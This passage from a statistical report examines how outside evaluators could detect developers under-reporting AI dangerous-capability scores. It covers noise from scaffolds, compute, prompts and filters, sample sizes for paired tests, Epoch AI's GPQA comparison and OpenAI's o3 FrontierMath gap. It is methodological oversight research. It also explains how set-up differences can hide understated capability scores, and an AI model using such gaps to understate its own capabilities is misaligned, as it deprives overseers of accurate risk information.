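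A test with 40 attempts and a 10% threshold is underpowered (original calculation). The tester can claim absence only after zero successes, because a model right at the threshold would have at most one success about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out such a model. A model with a true success rate of 2% has only a 45% chance of zero successes, so the test will usually fail to confirm that it is below the threshold.

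Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With five capabilities, the simplest correction lowers the allowed error rate for each test from 5% to 1%. Zero successes in 40 attempts is then no longer enough to show that the success rate is below a 10% threshold, and the tester would need 44 straight failures. They also propose checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping once it is sufficient, which takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

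Claiming absence from too few trials is different from under-reporting, since the developer may have published the correct score and drawn too strong a conclusion from it. A score of zero is only weak evidence of under-reporting, because a model with a true success rate of 5% will score 0 out of 40 about 13% of the time.

### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

None of these calculations accounts for set-up variation. Chandrahas acknowledges that *evalci* cannot correct for inconsistencies in how testers produced its input numbers.

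Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many benchmarks independently, looked for such inconsistencies in GPQA Diamond. The test has a simple format, a question with four possible answers, but four popular software packages for running it word the prompt differently and use default temperatures that range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI kept the set-up the same. The binomial standard error at that level is 3 points, so chance could easily explain the whole range.

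Epoch AI also reports that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. This is encouraging for the method because it shows that two parties can get similar scores on a simple test. But it provides little evidence about under-reporting, since developers have no obvious reason to understate their scores on a general science benchmark.

Scaffolds make a bigger difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Bjarnason and colleagues found an even larger gap for Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, which solved 63.5% of the tasks with their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one, R2E-Gym, at the same temperature. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, did slightly better with that scaffold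 than with the minimal one. An outsider who picks a scaffold for convenience could therefore get a much lower score than the developer did, even if both report their results honestly.

Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaged each model's scores over four runs, and found differences between providers for every model. Many of these differences came from faults, such as some providers rejecting requests when they were busy or cutting answers short. Amazon's service didn't receive the correct setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so a careful tester would probably see smaller gaps.

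The format of the request can also change a score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. An outsider who tests a closed model usually has to use the developer's service, but can still choose the interface and settings.

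Sometimes the two parties do not run the same tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. Each model's score on all 500 could fall anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide, depending on how many of the other 23 problems it would have solved (original calculation).

### Computing resources

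*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, such as memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

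To measure how resource limits affect scores, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. Removing the cap raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended level prevented more than half of the crashes, but the change in the success rate was within the noise, because most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6. With more memory, the agents could use approaches that had been impossible before. In one task, some models first installed a large collection of data-science software, which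 under strict limits used up the memory before they had written any solution code.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. It recommends being skeptical of gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Anthropic also notes that a developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outsiders can't easily do. It noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but didn't measure this.

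### Measurements on cyber and biology tests

Coding benchmarks are only a stand-in for dangerous-capability tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurement for hacking, from a joint exercise by government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU AI Office and an Australian team ran two unnamed open models on Cybench and on 79 InterCode tasks. They made ten attempts at each task and varied the temperature, prompt, tools and token limit one at a time.

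Most of these changes had little effect. On InterCode, two alternative prompts lowered one model's average from 67.5% to as low as 62.0%, and the other model's from 56.5% to as low as 50.8%. On Cybench, where both models solved about a tenth of the tasks or fewer, no prompt changed the average by more than 1.5 points. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect from prompts or from removing a tool. When the testers removed the Python tool, for example, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. Higher temperatures significantly reduced one model's success rate.

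Chance variation between attempts mattered more. On InterCode, one model had mixed results across attempts on 39 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did on 45. In the prompt experiment, the standard deviation between attempts reached 5.5 points on InterCode, compared with 2 to 3 points on Cybench. Cybench has fewer tasks, which would normally make its scores noisier, but they were close to zero and so had less room to vary.

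The exercise also showed that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. One model reached the lower limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it didn't solve more tasks when given more tokens.

That finding doesn't carry over to newer models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint analysis with the security company Irregular, AISI concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. It found that about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. Yet AISI has also published results for the same suite with a limit of 2.5 million. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. Two competent testers with different budgets could now get quite different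 scores for the same model.

If the developer states its budget, the outsider can match it without a separate run for every limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, sets a high spending limit and then counts how many tasks the agent solved within each lower limit. Seah and colleagues did something similar with tokens. The method is less reliable if the agent knows its budget, because it might have worked differently under a tighter one. The agents in *Beyond Success Rate* did not know their budget.

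No comparable experiment seems to exist for biology tests. Scores on multiple-choice biology tests may vary about as much as scores on GPQA Diamond if both parties use the same format, but a change of format can shift them widely, as it did for o3 on two versions of the virology test (59% and 44%). Written answers add another source of variation because testers often use a second model to grade them. Epoch AI says the choice of grading model can have a sizable effect on the score.

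### Turning ranges into standard deviations

Most of these studies report a range, but a power calculation needs a standard deviation. The conversion depends on how often testers land in each part of the range. The simplest assumption is that every value is equally likely, which gives

standard deviation = range / √12

A 15-point range then has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the developer and the outsider choose their set-ups independently, the variances of their scores add, and the paired difference has a standard deviation of √(4.3² + 4.3²), or 6.1 points. The table applies this method to the measurements above (original calculations).

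| Source of variation | Range (points) | Standard deviation, one tester | Standard deviation, paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, SWE-bench | 1.54 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Prompts, InterCode, second model | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Prompts and temperature, GPQA Diamond | 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Computing resources, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Scaffold, SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 11 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
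| Scaffold, SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

The assumption that every score in the range is equally likely is a guess. If half of all testers used the best set-up and half used the worst, a 15-point range would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points instead of 4.3. If scores formed a bell curve with 95% of them inside the range, the standard deviation would be 3.8 points.

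"Up to 15 points" describes the most sensitive case, so it probably overstates the variation for a typical model. But each study tried only a few set-ups, and testers in practice may differ by more. Some of the variation attributed to prompts is sampling error, and on GPQA Diamond perhaps all of it is.

### Three noise levels

The evidence is too limited to support a single standard deviation for a paired difference, so the outsider should try several. Illustrative values are 2 points for matched multiple-choice tests, 5 points for agentic tests, and 10 points for small or poorly documented tests. The table gives one combination of conditions that would produce each value (original calculations). The 1.5 points for leftover prompt differences is an assumption, and the 4.5 points comes from GPT-5's scaffold range.

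| Example | Sampling error | Set-up variation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 shared multiple-choice questions, ten answers per question from each party | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 shared agentic tasks, one run by each party, different scaffolds | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 40 shared tasks, one attempt per task by each party, different scaffolds | 9.1 | 4.5 | 10.2 |

Reaching the 2-point level requires both parties to use the same questions and format and to collect several answers per question. With one answer each per question, sampling error alone would be 4.1 points. The outsider could get below 5 points on a large agentic test by copying the developer's scaffold. If the only remaining differences were in computing resources, and were as large as Anthropic measured on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the combined figure would be about 3.2 points.

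With ten shared tasks and one attempt at each, sampling error would be even larger than ten points, reaching 18 under the same assumption about difficulty. Scores on very hard tests can be less noisy than the number of tasks suggests, as they were on Cybench. But these tests aren't necessarily better at revealing bias, because weak elicitation also takes fewer points off a score near zero.

All three levels describe scatter around an average difference of zero. They leave out any consistent gap between the two parties' set-ups, which would look like bias, and any variation shared by all of one developer's scores. The number of scores needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting the same bias takes 25 times as many scores at the 10-point level as at the 2-point level.

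## Sample sizes for comparing developers' scores with independent re-runs

An outsider who pairs developers' scores with independent re-runs needs about 22 pairs to detect a 3-point bias when the noise level is 5 points, and about 88 when it is 10 points. These numbers apply to the simplest bias test, which compares the average difference between paired scores with zero.

### The paired test

The outsider works in four steps:

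1. She matches each published score with an independent re-run of the same model version on the same evaluation, with the same questions, answer format and rule for counting attempts.
2. She subtracts the independent score from the published score to get the paired difference.
3. She averages the differences, then divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error of that average.
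4. She divides the average by its standard error. A result below −1.96 indicates that developers report low, and a result above 1.96 that they report high.

The first step, matching the scores, causes the most trouble because developers release several versions of a model under similar names. One version can also have several modes that score differently. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matches scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with developers' scores on up to thirteen benchmarks, even though the two parties may have used different settings. This loose matching produces more pairs but noisier differences. *Evaluation Cards* proposes labelling every score as the developer's, a third party's or a joint result, and flagging scores that more than one party has reported. These labels would help outsiders find candidate pairs, but they would still have to check the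 settings.

She should set her matching rules before calculating any differences. Otherwise she is likely to look for mismatches only in the pairs that surprise her.

### How many pairs

The sample size follows from the 2.8 rule. If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs, the smallest bias she can detect is b = 2.8 × s / √n. Solving for n gives

n = (2.8 × s / b)²

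The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. The table applies it to the three noise levels from the previous section, rounding up (original calculations).

| Bias to detect (points) | Pairs needed, s = 2 | Pairs needed, s = 5 | Pairs needed, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 196 | 784 |
| 3 | 4 | 22 | 88 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

A 10-point bias in developers' scores is easy to detect even in noisy data, but detecting a 1-point bias takes hundreds of pairs of developer and re-run scores unless the two set-ups match closely.

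The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because an outsider who estimates s from so few pairs needs a t-test, which has a stricter cut-off. PNNL's *One-Sample t-Test Design*, a US national laboratory's guide to environmental sampling, corrects for this by adding half the square of the normal cut-off to the sample size. For a two-sided 5% test, this adds 0.5 × 1.96², or about two pairs, so the 4, 22 and 88 pairs for a 3-point bias become 6, 24 and 90. A t-test always needs at least two pairs, because s can't be estimated from a single difference.

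A t-test also assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve, which is doubtful with few pairs. Chandrahas's software library includes a permutation test that avoids this assumption. It calculates how often an average as extreme as the observed one would occur if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, and the test can't reach significance at the 5% level. With six pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 3.1%.

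If the outsider commits in advance to looking only for low reporting, they can use a one-sided test with a multiplier of about 2.5, which reduces the number of pairs needed from 22 to 18, and from 88 to about 70.

The outsider can also reduce the number of pairs she needs by repeating her own runs. PNNL's guide has a second formula that splits the variance into variation between samples and error in analysing each one, then divides only the error part by the number of repeat analyses. Here, the equivalent parts are set-up variation and luck in answering. Repeating runs reduces only the luck, so her repeats leave the set-up variation and the luck in the developer's single run unchanged. In the earlier example of 40 shared tasks with one attempt at each, luck contributed 9.1 points to the standard deviation of the difference and set-up variation contributed 4.5. Detecting a 3-point bias would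 take 90 such pairs. She would need 58 if she ran every evaluation ten times and averaged the results, or 25 if the developer had done the same (original calculations).

So she would carry out 580 runs instead of 90 so that she needs 32 fewer pairs. This is worth doing if there are few models to test, but not if she can easily find more pairs.

### When only some scores are too low

The table assumes that the developer lowers every score by the same amount. In the earlier case of a developer that takes 5 points off only one fifth of its scores, the average bias is just 1 point. Mixing shifted and honest scores also adds variance. If a share q of the scores shifts by δ points,

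added variance = q × (1 − q) × δ² = 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4

At the 5-point noise level, the total variance is 25 + 4 = 29, so detecting a 5-point shift in one fifth of the scores takes 2.8² × 29 / 1², or about 227 pairs (original calculation). A uniform 5-point bias takes only 8. Most of the increase comes from the smaller average bias, 1 point instead of 5, since 196 pairs would be needed even without the added variance. A 10-point shift in one fifth of the scores would take about 80 pairs to detect, and a 3-point shift about 576.

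If the outsider can tell beforehand which fifth of the scores to suspect, she needs only 8 suspect pairs, or 10 with the t correction, and she could find 10 among about 50 published scores. If only half of the scores she suspects are really 5 points too low, their average bias is 2.5 points and she needs about 40 pairs. That is still far fewer than 227, but she would need about 200 published scores to find 40 suspects if one in five were suspect, as before.

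### Epoch AI's comparison of eight models

There seems to be no published test of this kind for dangerous-capability scores. The nearest example is Epoch AI's comparison of its own scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, with the scores developers reported. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI used the best-performing model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025. It took most of the published scores from release papers, blog posts or model documentation.

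For each model, it divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error of its own score. This is a z-test, which can be applied to a single pair of scores because it uses a known standard error instead of estimating one from the differences. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation of 2.8 times the standard error.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | Minimum detectable bias |
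|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

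None of the differences was significant. The two largest, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, were each one standard error from zero. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large 32% of the time. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overestimate their scores systematically. It noted that a developer could inflate a score by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, but found no evidence of that.

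The individual tests could have missed a substantial bias. For a model with a standard error of 2.7 points, the minimum detectable bias is 2.8 × 2.7, or about 7.6 points. If the developer had misreported the score by 3 points, the test would have had only a 20% chance of detecting it (original calculation).

Running eight tests doesn't fix this. If all eight developers were honest and each test had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Dividing the 5% among the eight tests, the simplest correction, raises the minimum detectable bias for that model from 7.6 to 9.7 points.

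### Pooling the eight models

Averaging the differences uses the data better if the question is whether developers in general misreport. The eight differences add up to +5.3 points, so the average is +0.66. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is the square root of the summed squares of the eight standard errors, divided by eight:

standard error = √58.5 / 8 = 0.96

The average is 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the pooled result is also null. Its minimum detectable bias is 2.8 × 0.96, or about 2.7 points (original calculations). Pooling can therefore detect a bias about a third as large as most of the single tests could, but only if the developers share it. If four developers had reported 3 points high and the other four 3 points low, the average would be zero.

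This standard error probably overstates the noise. Epoch AI calculates its standard errors with the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which includes the error from choosing questions. That error cancels here because both parties used the same questions.

The figures for GPT-5 suggest how much of the error remains. In Miller's formula, V is the variance from question difficulty and A the variance from luck in answering. For questions marked right or wrong, V + A equals the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is 0.845 × 0.155, or 0.131. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and averaging over 16 runs divides A by 16. Its standard error of 2.2 points then implies

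V + A / 16 = 198 × 0.022² = 0.096

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an A of about 0.037. The luck left in Epoch AI's average is √(0.037 / (16 × 198)), or about 0.3 points. Nearly all of the 2.2 points therefore comes from the choice of questions, which cancels in the comparison (original calculation, assuming GPT-5 had the usual 16 runs).

Random variation in the developer's own score does not cancel, and the z-test omits it. A single run of GPT-5 would add about 1.4 points of noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that testers usually average this benchmark over 8 to 32 runs, and 8 runs would reduce the developer's noise to about 0.5 points. In either case, the noise in the difference is well below 2.2 points, not counting any variation from differences in set-up.

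The same calculation doesn't work for every row. The standard errors for Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match a single run through 198 questions, and their scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers (145, 142 and 168). Epoch AI may therefore have run these three models only once. If so, random variation in the models' answers during Epoch AI's run is still a sizable part of the noise, though the error from the choice of questions cancels.

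The spread of the differences gives a second estimate of the noise. If Epoch AI's standard errors were correct, the differences would typically be about 2.7 points from zero. The observed standard deviation of the differences is 1.6 points, even though it includes set-up variation and chance variation in the developers' scores. This is slightly below the 2 points suggested earlier for matched multiple-choice tests.

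With a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error of the average is 0.58 points. For eight pairs, the t correction raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.3. The minimum detectable bias is then about 1.9 points, down from 2.7. The average of +0.66 still isn't significant, and a 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from −0.7 to +2.0 points. The permutation test result isn't significant either, since random signs would give an average at least this far from zero 29% of the time.

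However, eight pairs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.3 points. Even if Epoch AI's standard errors were correct, differences as small as these would occur about 7% of the time (original calculations). The stronger reason for using the lower figure is that the two parties used the same questions.

### Two doubtful pairs

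The pooled result depends heavily on Mistral Large, which has the largest negative difference. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for this model, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. This difference is therefore between two outsiders' scores and can't show how Mistral reports its own results.

Without that pair, the average difference rises to +1.1 points and the standard deviation falls to 1.0. The average is then 3.0 standard errors above zero, and a t-test gives a 2% probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no bias. Dropping the pair therefore turns a null result into a significant finding that developers report slightly high scores. There is a good reason, unrelated to the pair's value, to drop it, but anyone who does so now has already seen how it changes the result.

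In the pair for Claude Opus 4.1, Epoch AI seems to have compared its own score for that model with Anthropic's score for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives 74.9% as the score of Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, the company tested the newer model on GPQA Diamond with extended thinking. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1*, lists the resulting score as 80.9%, which he had the model read from a screenshot of Anthropic's results.

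Replacing 74.9% with 80.9% wouldn't make the two scores comparable. Epoch AI's 73.2% is close to what the older model scored without extended thinking, which suggests that Epoch AI tested the newer model without it too. If so, the new difference of +7.7 points, or 2.4 standard errors, would mostly measure the benefit of extended thinking, even though it would look as if Anthropic had overstated its model's ability.

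One such mismatch also makes the whole test less sensitive. With 80.9% in the table, the standard deviation of the eight differences rises from 1.6 to 3.0 points, and the number of pairs needed to detect a 1-point bias rises from about 24 to 73 (original calculation, including the t correction).

If the outsider drops both doubtful pairs, six remain, with an average difference of +1.05 points. The probability of a result at least this extreme is about 6% under both a t-test and the permutation test. Developers may well report scores about a point higher than Epoch AI measures. This could be because they choose flattering results, or simply because they know which prompt and settings suit their own model.

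Larger gaps exist outside the eight. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, but says developers often don't report the prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find. Epoch AI left the model out of the comparison because it included only one per developer.

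An independent score can also be too low because of how the tester marks answers. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing would score 25%. If a developer under-reported its score by 5 points and formatting failures also lowered the independent score by 5 points, the two scores would match and the test would miss the bias.

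### A test on which developers want to score high

Even with perfect matching, this comparison would provide little evidence about dangerous-capability scores, because developers want to score high on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI was therefore looking for inflated scores.

With one model per developer, the data also can't separate a company's reporting habits from a one-off difference in a single release. GPT-5's difference of +1.2 points could reflect how OpenAI usually reports scores, or only that run of that model. Estimating a bias for each company would require several models from each. At the observed spread of 1.6 points, detecting a 1-point bias would require about 24 pairs per company, or 192 for all eight (original calculation). Because Epoch AI chose the best-performing model from each developer, its sample also can't show whether companies report their smaller models differently.

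The low noise is unlikely to carry over to hacking or AI research tasks either. With eight pairs, the minimum detectable bias is about 5.8 points at the 5-point noise level and about 11.5 points at the 10-point level (original calculations, with the t correction). The single changes to the InterCode-CTF agent described earlier each lowered its score by between 2.4 and 9.4 points. Eight pairs at the 5-point level would reliably detect only the largest of these drops.

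## What can be learned when the true capability is unknown

The sample sizes for paired scores assume that an independent re-run gives the honest score on average. If the outsider consistently gets lower scores than the testing claimed in the developer's report would have produced, her average will be too low however many pairs she collects. She needs a limit on how far off her scores could be, or another source of information about the model.

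### Two unknowns and one difference

As before, h is the honest score and p the published score. Let r be the outsider's re-run score. Then

p = h + b + e

r = h + g + u

where b is the developer's bias, which is negative if it reports low, and g is the outsider's shortfall, which is negative if her set-up gets too little out of the model. The random errors e and u average zero. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

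p − r = (b − g) + (e − u)

The honest score drops out, which is why the outsider can run the test without knowing it. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the random part, e − u. But the average then settles on b − g, and she wants to know b. These three situations all produce an average difference of +2 points (invented numbers):

| Developer's bias (b) | Outsider's shortfall (g) | Average difference |
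|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +2 |
| −5 | −7 | +2 |
| +2 | 0 | +2 |

The developer is honest in the first row, under-reports by 5 points in the second, and over-reports in the third. At the 5-point noise level, the average has a standard error of 1.1 points with 22 pairs and 0.11 points with 2,200. With 2,200 pairs, the outsider would know the +2 very precisely but still couldn't tell which row describes the developer, which statisticians call an identification problem.

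### Why outsiders usually fall short

The shortfall is more likely to be negative than positive. A developer knows which prompts and tools suit its model, can run it for as long as it likes, and doesn't depend on a public service that rejects requests when busy. Even a developer that wants its results to be reproducible can't always make them so. OpenAI (2025) warned in its announcement of o3 and o4-mini that outsiders might not be able to reproduce its web-browsing results exactly, because its public API used a different search engine from ChatGPT.

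Epoch AI's records for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems, contain several examples. The November 2025 change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a tenfold increase in the number of tokens a model could use, because models were increasingly running out. Technical failures also counted against some models. Epoch AI gave a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 10%, but had marked 21 of the 290 problems wrong because the model's service kept returning errors. Its score could have been anywhere from 10% to 17%, depending on how many of those problems it would have solved. Grok 4 scored 2% on the 48 hardest problems, with errors on eight of them, so its score could have been as high as 19% (original calculations).

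Outsiders face another obstacle when they test for dangerous capabilities, because companies try to stop the public from getting dangerous answers. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that some services silently dropped up to 78.6% of replies before they reached the user. An outsider who counts dropped replies as failures is partly measuring the company's filter, which the developer can switch off for its own tests.

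All of these shortfalls can hide under-reporting, as formatting failures did in the earlier GPQA Diamond example.

The shortfall g can also be positive, which makes an honest developer seem to under-report. This may have happened when METR's score on AI research tasks was 30 points higher than Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model in a livestream. According to a transcript by Coconote, the presenters said that existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath and that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", which means using a great deal of computing on each problem. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result, which was closer to 10% according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025).

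The 15-point gap is too large to be luck. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the binomial standard errors are 3.2 and 1.8 points, and the gap is about four times its standard error of 3.7 (original calculation). The gap has several innocent explanations, some of them well documented, but someone applying a bias test mechanically would conclude that OpenAI had overstated its score.

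The two parties tested different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the one it had shown in December. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products, and offered users less computing per problem. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested both versions itself. On the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, the December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more. The released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI's reporting can't have caused this drop, because ARC Prize ran both tests. However, the computing levels weren't equivalent, and OpenAI said the December version's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so it's unknown how much of the drop each change caused.

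Epoch AI says the FrontierMath gap may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful internal scaffold, allowed more computing, or benefited from a different selection of problems. If the larger set of 290 problems contains OpenAI's 180, the different selection explains at most about 10 of the gap's 15 points (original calculation). A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45, and solving only those 45 would still give 15.5% of 290.

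A less innocent explanation is that the developer may also have trained on the test problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions except for a planned holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* mentions a verbal agreement that barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Epoch AI could look for a lower score on the holdout set, but with only 50 problems it could reliably detect only a large drop. If a model scored 25% on the other 250, its holdout score would have to be about 19 points lower, at 6%, for Epoch AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (original calculation).

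There may be no gap to explain. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements for o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's result for o3 is close to the lower one. Glazer didn't know what the higher scores meant, but suggested some combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting. The difference between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is about zero if an outsider uses OpenAI's lower figure, and 15 points if they use the headline figure.

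The o3-mini gap was larger. OpenAI reported over 32% when it told the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11%. OpenAI called its number provisional. *FrontierMath* problems reward long reasoning, and Glazer, who had the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long, with the model catching many of its own errors. Heavy use of computing is therefore a plausible cause of the gap. But Epoch AI said in a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, "We lack full insight into their methods."

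OpenAI had a strong incentive to get a high score on FrontierMath, so the case is not direct evidence about under-reporting. But it shows how much scores can differ between two set-ups. If a developer's set-up gave it a similar 15-point advantage over an outside evaluator on a hacking test, the developer could under-report its score by 10 points and still publish a score 5 points above the outsider's.

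### Putting a limit on the set-up difference

The outsider can still draw a conclusion if she is willing to assume a limit. Suppose the average set-up difference is at most C points in either direction, so that g lies between −C and +C. Since the average difference estimates b − g, the bias b equals the average difference plus g, and must lie within C points of the average difference, give or take sampling error. She can claim a bias only if

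size of the average difference > C + 1.96 × standard error

Suppose a developer's scores average 4 points below the outsider's, with a standard error of 1 point. The gap is four standard errors from zero, which would be strong evidence of under-reporting if set-up differences had no effect. But if they could shift the gap by up to C = 5 points in either direction, the bias could be anywhere from −4 − 5 = −9 to −4 + 5 = +1. Sampling error widens this range to about −11 to +3. The range includes zero, so the developer may be honest. The gap would have to exceed 5 + 1.96, or about 7 points, to show bias.

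A hundred times as many pairs would cut the standard error to 0.1. The gap would then be 40 standard errors from zero, but the range would still run from −9.2 to +1.2 (original calculations).

She can also calculate how small C would have to be for the gap to count as proof. The answer is 4 − 1.96, or about 2 points. If she publishes this number, readers who disagree about C can each compare their own estimate with it.

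An assumption about which set-up is better helps more than extra data. Suppose she is confident that her set-up is never better than the one the developer claimed, so g lies between −5 and 0. The same 4-point gap then implies a bias between −9 and −4, or between −11 and −2 with sampling error, which shows that the developer under-reports. If the two parties' scores instead match on average, the developer could still be under-reporting by up to 5 points, before allowing for sampling error. But METR's result shows that outsiders sometimes do better than developers, so she would have to defend the assumption for the particular test.

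The limit also changes the sample size. If B is the size of the bias and s the standard deviation of the paired differences, the number of pairs needed becomes

n = (2.8 × s / (B − C))²

The table applies this at the 5-point noise level, leaving out the small correction for estimating s (original calculations).

| Limit on set-up difference (C) | Pairs needed for a 5-point bias | Pairs needed for a 10-point bias |
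|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 49 | 4 |
| 5 | No number is enough | 8 |
| 8 | No number is enough | 49 |

These figures assume that the actual set-up difference is zero, although the outsider can't rule out a larger one. If her set-up really does produce scores 5 points lower than the developer's, the developer can under-report by 5 points before its scores drop below hers. With C at 5 and a standard error of 1 point, the bias would then have to be about 13 points for her to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

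### Choosing the limit

C has to cover the average set-up difference, which should be smaller than the worst case for any single model. Epoch AI lists worst cases of 15 points for scaffolds and 23 for interfaces, but developers' scores on GPQA Diamond were within about a point of Epoch AI's on average. A C of 1 or 2 points may be defensible for multiple-choice tests in a matched format. For agentic tests with an undisclosed scaffold, 5 points could easily be too low, and on FrontierMath even 15 wouldn't have covered the o3-mini gap.

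The best way to lower C is to use the developer's scaffold, prompts and settings. Without those, the outsider could measure her shortfall on tests where the developer has no reason to understate its scores. Suppose the developer's scores average 3 points above hers on ordinary coding tests and 1 point below hers on hacking tests, a relative drop of 4 points. If her shortfall is the same on both kinds of test, the subtraction cancels it, and the 4 points measure how differently the developer reports the two.

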